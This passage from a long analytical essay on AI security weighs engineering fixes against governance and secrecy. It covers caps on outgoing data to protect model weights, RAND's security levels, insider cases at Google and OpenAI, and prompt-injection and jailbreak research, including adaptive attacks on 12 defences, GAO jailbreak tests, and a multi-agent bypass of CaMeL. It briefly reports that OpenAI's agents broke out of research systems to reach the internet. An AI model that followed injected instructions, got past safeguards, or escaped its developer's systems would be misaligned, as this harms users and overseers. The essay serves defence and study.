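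The hole was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the defenders, so no patch existed. Ordinary controls could still have mattered afterwards, because the agents had to move through OpenAI's research systems to reach one with an internet connection. A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) briefing published that month, which Mogull and Lee helped write, recommends that companies block unapproved outbound connections from the riskiest agents and install an emergency shutdown that works independently of the agent. Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, adds that isolation should be designed on the assumption that the agent is hostile.

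The briefing calls conventional controls necessary but insufficient against a system that will try any available path to its goal. Gadi Evron, who led the work, wants controls inside the agents to monitor their decisions, and would rely less on sandboxing. This is largely a dispute between engineers about which controls to build.

Good controls also need competent users. During the attack, the agents ran code on the systems of Modal, a cloud company. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own isolation held. If he is right, Modal's controls worked as designed, but the customer had in effect given everyone permission.

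### How a slow connection protects model weights

A cap on outgoing data is a simple control that doesn't depend on how an agent or a thief behaves. Suppose a developer's model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, for a total of 8 trillion bits. If the only connection out of the data centre carries at most one megabit (one million bits) a second, a thief would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy out all the weights.

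| Cap on the outgoing link | Time to send 8 trillion bits |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1,000 megabits a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The cap limits how many answers a model can send at once. One megabit a second is about 125,000 characters of plain text. If the model writes each answer at 400 characters a second, the link can carry roughly 300 answers at once. A service that writes 300,000 answers at once would need the speed in the bottom row of the table, at which an attacker could copy out the weights in a couple of hours. A tight cap therefore suits an unreleased model in a research cluster much better than a popular product.

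The 93-day estimate also holds only if the limit applies to all outgoing traffic together and no other route exists, such as a person walking out with a storage drive. It requires that no second copy of the weights sits on a less protected server and that the thief needs the weights at full size. A copy that used half a byte per weight would take about 46 days and might still be good enough to use.

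Bad management could defeat the cap without any fault in the equipment. An engineer might raise it for one night to move a backup and forget to lower it. Several teams might each get an exemption. One administrator might be able to change the setting alone, so anyone who stole that account could change it too.

The cap gives a company more time to notice a theft, but it is of little use unless someone monitors the traffic. Suppose that whoever checks the traffic each day has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing a theft in progress. Over 93 days, that reviewer would catch it more than 99 per cent of the time if each day's chance were independent. It probably wouldn't be, since a person who misreads the graph on Monday may misread it the same way on Tuesday. At 1,000 megabits a second, the theft would usually be over before the next check. A tight cap therefore lets a company get by with mediocre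 monitoring.

### The complaint about paperwork

Engineers often object that governance rewards paper compliance, in which a company produces the documents a rule requires without becoming more secure. Paper compliance is tempting because an auditor can confirm in minutes that a policy exists, but needs skill and time to find out whether it stops an attacker.

Login rules are a good example. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024), based on customers of its login service, found that 66 per cent of workforce users had multi-factor authentication in January 2024, which requires something beyond a password. Only 3 per cent used the open standard behind Cloudflare's keys, and 6 per cent used Okta's own phishing-resistant product. A company whose staff type one-time codes could truthfully tick a box marked "multi-factor authentication", yet a fake page like the one that fooled Cloudflare's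 three employees could still let attackers in.

The same example shows how checklists fall behind. A rule that requires one-time codes is a sensible answer to stolen passwords until attackers learn to relay the codes. Someone then has to notice, rewrite the rule and wait for companies to follow it. Meanwhile, companies that obeyed the old rule have some reason to think they are safe.

Engineers also distrust any policy that isn't enforced by technical controls. The widespread use of unapproved AI tools at work suggests that written rules achieve little by themselves. In contrast, a mail server that blocks contracts from being sent outside the company restricts both employees and AI assistants.

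Heiser, who helped create seL4, makes a related complaint about his own profession. He writes that traditional high-assurance software, which developers build through demanding procedures, costs at least as much as seL4's proof did and "provides no guarantees". Unlike records of those procedures, which show that people worked carefully, a proof establishes properties of the code itself.

These objections are strongest against badly written rules. Engineers would have much less to complain about if a regulator required phishing-resistant logins, or asked a company to demonstrate that its mail server blocks a test message. None of these examples include breach data, which we would need to tell how often real rules produce only paperwork.

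### Why known remedies waited so long

Advocates of governance reply, with good reason, that if engineering settled the matter, companies would adopt its successes quickly, and they often haven't. In 1988 the Morris worm spread through a memory error of the kind described above, and Android's count of such errors was still 223 in 2019. seL4's proof dates from 2009, yet few people outside specialist fields use the kernel. In January 2025, 93 per cent of Okta's workforce users still used passwords and only a mid-teens percentage used phishing-resistant methods, according to SC Media's *Phishing-resistant authentication is taking off*.

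Some of that delay had technical causes. Java already prevented most memory errors in the 1990s, but Vander Stoep says that neither Java nor Kotlin can replace the languages engineers need for the lowest layers of an operating system. Rust can, but its first stable release came in 2015. Formal verification spread slowly because it was expensive and hard to use. Heiser says that most successful seL4 projects involved either its creators or several graduates of his university. Better management could not have removed these obstacles, although more money for research might have.

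Hardware keys are the best example for the governance side. They worked and companies could already buy them, but most did not. Even here the technology made some difference. Use of Okta's own product, an app that runs on devices staff already have, tripled from 2 to 6 per cent in the year when use of the open standard rose from 2 to 3 per cent.

The delays therefore show that institutions largely decide when a remedy comes into use. They do not show that an extra pound spent on governance does more good than one spent on engineering, because a cheap, easy remedy needs much less governance to spread. They also provide little evidence about what happens after adoption. Google had to decide to use Rust, train its staff and keep paying for the work, but the owners of new Android phones benefited without deciding anything.

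The division of labour may not be as clean for AI agents. A vendor can choose a memory-safe language on behalf of every customer, but each hospital that uses a booking agent still has to decide what that agent is allowed to access.

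## The view that AI developers need secrecy more than openness

People who want more secrecy from AI developers argue that a developer that loses its model weights cannot get them back, whereas a hospital that gives its booking agent too much access can later reduce it. They agree that institutions matter, but they have in mind a secure government facility. Its managers vet people before hiring them, keep each project's information separate, and tell employees only what their work requires, a rule called need-to-know.

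Ordinary software benefits from openness because a vendor that learns of a flaw can usually patch it. But a patch cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. Whoever has a copy can make more, and the developer cannot switch any of them off.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want a model's weights. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost well under a cent per thousand words, and the thief would need little else. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

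The need for secrecy depends on the model. A stolen model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, and weights that a developer publishes on purpose need no guarding. In 2024 RAND counted only one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. This doesn't show that weights are safe, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. But since those attacks aren't public, outsiders have to take the experts' word for how often states succeed.

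### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed just over 30 experts, searched for real attacks on digital systems, and listed 38 methods of stealing model weights, in nine categories. Seven of the methods involve physical access, from planting a portable device to a military takeover of the building. Another five involve people, for instance through bribery, extortion or getting an accomplice hired, bringing the total to almost a third of the list. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

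RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A company has to meet the lower levels before it can claim a higher one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who uses them |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights only on servers; require hardware security keys |
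| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Stop even authorised staff from copying weights freely; require two people to approve sensitive code |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Cap outgoing data in hardware; give the security team a veto |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network; supervise everyone who enters |

About 50 of the roughly 165 measures in RAND's summary tables fall under headings such as staff, testing, incident response, the security team and company policy. Probably even more depend on people and procedures, because RAND lists guards, visitor logs and two-person approval under the protection of model weights. But RAND shares the engineers' distrust of written rules. At its third security level, it tells companies to enforce policies through code wherever feasible, instead of relying on employees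 to follow instructions.

The third level is the first that RAND designed to stop insiders, and it limits how many people can access the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them.

The number of people with access to the restricted interface matters even when the technical control works, as RAND's figures show. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte of output a month for each researcher and a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. One thief would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or five months for a copy a quarter of the size. RAND recommends a large safety margin to allow for such smaller copies, but its examples don't leave one. If all 50 accounts used their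 full quotas, their output each year would equal 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model, whereas RAND's suggested ceiling for all output is 1 per cent. To stay under that ceiling, a company would have to cut the quotas, the number of accounts, or both.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and RAND does not compare breach rates at companies on different levels. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought level three would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that a company could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

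### Work on the highest level since 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level five, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers, and they want those developers to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

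Their design resembles an intelligence agency's premises. Developers would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, in soundproofed and normally windowless rooms. Visitors would enter through two sets of interlocking doors, nobody could use a wireless device, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Developers would sort their staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those with more access.

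Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. They also find that current AI chips lack some of the protections the design needs. Although they count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as a kind of insider, the first draft has no measures aimed specifically at such a model.

A network with no outside connection cannot run a public chatbot, so the design mainly suits a developer that uses its best models for its own research. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a less extreme safeguard, which would verify how a model runs to detect hidden theft. The goal is to make such a theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

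It is hard to tell where developers stand on RAND's scale. The draft standard acknowledges OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but says this does not imply their endorsement. A plan to reach level five by 2028 or 2029 suggests that developers had not reached it when the draft appeared in March 2026. OpenAI said its security programme is designed to protect against insiders, cybercriminals and nation states, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The statement gives no level, so a customer cannot tell from it which of these attackers OpenAI could stop.

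A developer that guards only its model weights leaves its methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Someone can give these away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights and lists 44 ways to steal them. It also says that most leading developers might already be taking the measures it requires for the lower levels of security.

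### Warnings inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees thought the company was doing much less about security than it should. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report that The Indian Express carried, that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

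Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages. Three people said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including those that isolate models during tests.

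OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both sides may be right, since many of the complaints are about the past, while many of the answers describe what happens now.

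The sources are anonymous, but two intrusions give their account some support. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but this would do little to reassure someone who believes in need-to-know access, because a thief can read such channels with just one employee's account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later gave some board members a memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In July 2026, according to the security company Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and got as far as the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

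The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search through that much material. Wide internal access is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, which is a stronger argument for compartments than a general appeal to foreign spies.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, commercial pressure can weaken protection even for secrets that a developer has strong reasons to keep. OpenAI may since have changed its priorities. One source said that in August, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure.

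### Two insider cases

The stronger of the two cases comes from Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former engineer there, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. When prosecutors charged him in 2024, they said he had uploaded more than 500 files over about a year. The files described the data centres that Google used to train its models. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he allegedly copied material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection.

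The OpenAI case has not yet gone to trial. Prosecutors accuse an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no security camera when someone installed the device, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports further allegations that, on 5 October, footage showed Alfozan checking behind the television and security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

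The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, and prosecutors pointed to his contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him. But in November the prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

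On 24 November the judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, having earlier kept him in custody as a flight risk. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors still say they found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. They also objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

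OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Whoever planted the recorder wanted to capture conversations, and the Google files described infrastructure, so neither case shows that insiders are stealing weights. Both cases support keeping methods and plans secret, which is harder than keeping weights secret.

A secure facility's rules might have helped prevent some of what prosecutors allege happened at OpenAI. They say Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, and compartmentalising information could have kept this from him. The benefit of RAND's other measures is less obvious. Its third security level recommends sweeping the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month, but OpenAI found the device in this case within about two days. The reports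 also don't show that deeper vetting would have found anything when OpenAI hired him in 2025.

### What a developer could keep secret

Secrecy costs the public more in some cases than in others, depending on what the developer hides.

| What the developer keeps secret | Gain from secrecy | Loss of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief cannot run the model without safeguards or monitoring | Outsiders cannot study the model's internals or test it without the developer's permission |
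| Model designs and training methods | Rivals and hostile states have to do the research themselves | Outsiders cannot check how the developer built the model or look for flaws that other models share |
| Defences | Attackers have to find out what the company monitors and where it has set traps | Customers cannot tell strong protection from weak |
| Incidents | Other attackers do not learn of a route that still works | Victims cannot protect themselves and other developers repeat the mistake |
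| Test results | People planning misuse do not learn what the model can help them do | Customers and governments have to trust the developer's account |

The argument that nobody can undo a theft is strongest for model weights. They are like the key in Kerckhoffs' principle, which tells cryptographers to keep the key secret and assume that the enemy knows everything else about the system. The argument also works for designs, because nobody can make a rival forget a method. It is much weaker for security incidents, because once a developer has closed the route an attacker used, keeping the incident secret protects little except the developer's reputation.

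The choice between secrecy and openness is harder for flaws that nobody knows how to fix, such as prompt injection. Publishing a new version of the attack helps attackers, and developers can't patch the flaw in response. But attackers may discover it anyway, and customers who have never heard of it have no reason to restrict what their assistants can open.

Schneier rejects the idea that secrecy ensures security. According to Aspiration, which hosted a discussion with him on openness in AI, he argues that secrecy often protects profits and shields flawed systems from scrutiny. He contrasts AI with aviation, where the industry chose to make black-box data public after a crash so everyone could learn from it. This is a good argument for publishing incidents and test results, but it has little force against guarding model weights, because developers can publish that information without releasing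 the weights.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a developer can share security information with selected outsiders without making it public. RAND's security levels already work this way. The second requires an outside review, rewards for people who report flaws, and reports of severe breaches to law enforcement. The third gives an expert outside team the system's design, its code and employee credentials, so that the team can test what an insider could do. The fourth is the first level at which RAND tells companies to treat details of how they protect the weights as sensitive. RAND also warns against leaving security entirely to a company whose responsibilities extend beyond its own finances.

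The value of selective disclosure still depends on who decides what is disclosed and to whom. A developer that chooses and pays the outside team has the same reason as the vendors Anderson studied to prefer a lenient one. If the team is not allowed to publish its findings, the public has to trust the developer's summary.

The warnings at OpenAI illustrate the problem. Leaders and board members heard them for years, yet many details became public only when people spoke to Reuters. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced it was planning another internal "security sprint". The timing may be a coincidence, since the company had reportedly moved engineers to security work in August. But anyone who proposes selective disclosure should be able to say who outside OpenAI would have received those warnings and what that person could have made the company do.

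## Can the weaknesses of AI systems be fixed by technical means?

All three views depend partly on whether engineers can remove the weaknesses specific to AI systems. If they can, a company's managers mainly have to install the fix and keep it working. If they can't, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, which uses are too dangerous, and who pays when an attack succeeds, and these are governance decisions even when an engineer makes them.

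The two weaknesses that matter most here are prompt injection, in which the attacker is an outsider, and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules, for instance to get help with a weapon. Both attacks rely on carefully chosen words, but the most promising remedy for prompt injection does nothing to prevent jailbreaks.

### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

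Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the language SQL to give databases commands. Suppose a website asks for a customer's surname and pastes the answer into a command that looks up the customer. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as text, even if it looks like a command.

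David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and any text the model is given to read, such as a stranger's email. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the email as data or training the model to give it less weight. But the model still responds to the label by predicting tokens, so an attacker can look for wording that outweighs it.

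In one of his examples, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the CV, and the model may obey. Blocking known phrases achieves little because an attacker can keep rephrasing the line.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects language models to remain confusable. He advises companies to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with conventional software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

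David C writes that engineers may never fully solve the problem, but his argument concerns how current models work and does not prove that a fix is impossible. He also points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after they were first described, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. The fix was known but took years to spread, as with memory errors.

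### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But designers in this field usually test against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a generic attack program with little computing power.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave attackers more advantages by letting them adapt to each defence and use a large amount of computing power. In the automated attacks, a program proposed wording, measured how well it worked and used the result to propose better wording. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

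| Kind of defence | How it works | How often automated attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (three defences) | Mark out text by its source, repeat the user's request, or add a specially optimised instruction | More than 95% against each |
| Training (three) | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (four) | Have a separate model block suspicious text | More than 90% against three, 71% against the other |
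| Hidden checks (two) | Run a secret test to see whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | Every case against one; 76% against the other, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

These success rates are much higher than those of the earlier fixed attacks, which had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two of the prompting defences and 2 per cent against one of the trained models. Hiding the design of the defence in the last row of the table reduced the attacker's success rate from 95 to 76 per cent. This gives some support to the argument for secrecy, but most attacks still succeeded.

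On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human contestants succeeded in all of them. The human figure means that at least one of hundreds of people succeeded in each scenario, so it doesn't measure how likely a single criminal is to succeed. The percentages in the table also come from different benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to which defence is best.

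A more general limitation is that Nasr and colleagues asked whether a well-resourced attacker could succeed, but not how many resources the attack would take. A defence that forces a thief to use a day of computing time on each victim might still prevent many thefts. The researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, but regard filters as only one part of a broader defence.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

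The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, wrote in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tried to jailbreak four widely used platforms (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok). They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk. All four platforms resisted to some extent, such as by refusing requests or suspending an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

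The GAO released its report on 18 November 2026 and withheld the prompts. After consulting experts, it concluded that the plans were largely viable, although whether a real attack succeeded would also depend on other things.

All four attempts succeeded, but four is a very small sample. If the platforms were equally easy to jailbreak and the tests were independent, the result would rule out only success rates below about 47 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own tests were too few for statistical significance, captured a single point in time, and could not support comparisons between platforms.

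The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports Anthropic's objection that the GAO had not measured what someone could achieve without an AI model. The tests therefore show that the safeguards failed, but not how much more dangerous that failure would make an attacker.

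Developers have since replaced some of the models. The GAO tested consumer versions available in the spring, including Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. OpenAI told the GAO that three of the responses had fallen short of its policies and that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced them. This is encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues warn about this kind of test, which uses old attacks on a new defence. The investigators would have to try new prompts to find out whether GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak.

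Tightening these safeguards past a certain point may also make the products worse. The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), which draws on tests of three platforms, concludes with moderate confidence that developers are unlikely to improve safety significantly while keeping full functionality for legitimate users. A chemistry student and a bomber may ask the same question, so a model that refuses the bomber will often have to refuse the student too.

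A developer can treat some users as less risky than others. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told the GAO that its moderation policies vary and that paid US accounts, like those the investigators used, are lower risk than free or foreign ones. Software can apply such a rule automatically, but people at the company had to decide which customers to trust.

### How CaMeL limits a deceived agent

Engineers can better protect against prompt injection by assuming that an attacker will deceive the model and limiting what the model can do. A leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Five of its designers later worked with Nasr on breaking the 12 defences, which did not include CaMeL.

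CaMeL divides the work between two language models and conventional software (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a manager.

1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but never sees the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
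2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
3. When the program reaches the summary, a separate quarantined model reads the mail and writes it. This model cannot send email, open files or use any other tool.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the company's security policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

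If a stranger's message contains an instruction to forward recent contracts, only the quarantined model reads it. The instruction might spoil the summary, but the program has no step that opens the contracts or sends anything to a second address. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack, so rewording the message and resending it many times doesn't help the stranger.

CaMeL leaves several things unprotected. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the system trusts whatever the user types, so it doesn't help if someone tricks the user into typing a malicious request. For the same reason, it cannot prevent jailbreaks. It also doesn't inspect the final text, so an employee who reads an attacker's instruction in a summary might carry it out. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if the time an action takes depends on a secret.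 Because the privileged model writes the program, CaMeL offers little protection against an agent that exceeds its authorisation without an attacker's involvement.

CaMeL also makes the assistant less useful. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email, making payments and booking travel. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30 per cent, while the rival system that the paper proposes completed 59. The rival's designers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's software for it, so the lower figure may partly reflect their set-up. *ToolFence* (2026) adds that CaMeL is significantly slower than simpler defences because it generates longer programs.

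Some requests conflict with the design. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email asks, the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the email. A company could trust messages from the manager's address, but then anyone who took over the manager's account could control the assistant.

The security policies also need attention. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

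### Newer tests and published attack rates

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it correctly. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants' details, then asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of those details. The coordinator got the details from a database agent, had them summarised and sent a messaging agent a request containing the summary and the hidden instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

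Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such group of two or more agents will have the same gap if one of them can read untrusted data. Their solution resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another its instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any attempt to put outside data in the instructions.

In tests on five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL individually, and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. On another benchmark, individual CaMeL reduced the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by less than one further point for those two models. If this pattern continues, the protection will reduce performance less as models improve.

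The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 949 attacked tasks for each model the true rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent, and the attacks came from a fixed benchmark. One model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.0 per cent even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. A better reason to trust the separate channels is that the interpreter enforces them whatever the attacker writes. Tallam and Miller recommend a machine-checked proof that secret data in CaMeL cannot affect public outputs except through approved channels.

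*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models that were not protected by CaMeL. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

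These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8 per cent succeeded. They also had information that a real attacker would often lack, including the earlier conversation and the exact action they needed to trigger.

A finished attack can work much more often than the average attempt. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, combined two conventional software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers had at first thought the software flaws were useless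 to attackers.

### When attackers keep trying

A low failure rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a defence. The chance that the defence holds for 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With a failure rate of *p* and *n* independent tries, the attacker's chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

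| Failure rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (the best model in the contest) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 8.5% (the worst model in the contest) | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

To keep the chance of even one successful attack in a million attempts below 1 per cent, a developer would need to reduce the attack success rate to about one in 100 million. A contest of this size could not confirm a rate that low. Even if all 272,000 attempts had been made against a single model and none had succeeded, the result would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate was below about one in 90,000.

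However, the tries may not be independent. Suppose a model always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never fails in the other 99. Its average failure rate is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who picks a scenario at random and tries it 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent if the tries were independent. Real models probably fall between these extremes. In the contest, some combinations of model and scenario produced no successful attacks, though participants may have tried them less.

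Attackers can also raise their chances by learning from their failures, as the automated attacks run by Nasr and colleagues did. A successful attack may be reusable too. Dziemian and colleagues identified strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They also found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. This fits a constant failure rate, but the totals combine many people of very different ability, so they don't show that one attacker's attempts are independent.

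A company that can't improve the model can still reduce its risk by reading the logs. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, which may leave failed actions in the logs. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success and someone notices the failures and blocks the sender after ten tries, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 63 per cent over a hundred tries. This doesn't help if the attacker succeeds early or practises on another copy of the model.

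### Results that would move each side

Advocates of governance should concede part of their case if a design like CaMeL withstands months of attack by skilled people who know exactly how it works. The test would have to use real products, and the protected agents would have to complete nearly as many tasks as unprotected ones. Prompt injection would then start to resemble the memory errors that safer programming languages have almost eliminated. The equivalent evidence for jailbreaks would be a larger repeat of the GAO's tests in which investigators used new prompts and mostly failed.

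Engineers should concede part of the argument if attackers keep finding gaps between well-protected components, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did, and each repair leaves another gap. They should also concede it if the protection works but companies turn it off because it blocks too much ordinary work. Each company would then have to keep deciding how much risk to accept for as long as it used the agent.

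Some of this evidence may arrive soon. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, has repeated it several times and is now holding a three-week competition that pays people to attack production agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The results would be most useful if Gray Swan also published how many ordinary tasks each agent completed with its defences on, since an agent can be hard to hijack because it refuses legitimate tasks too.

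## What failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

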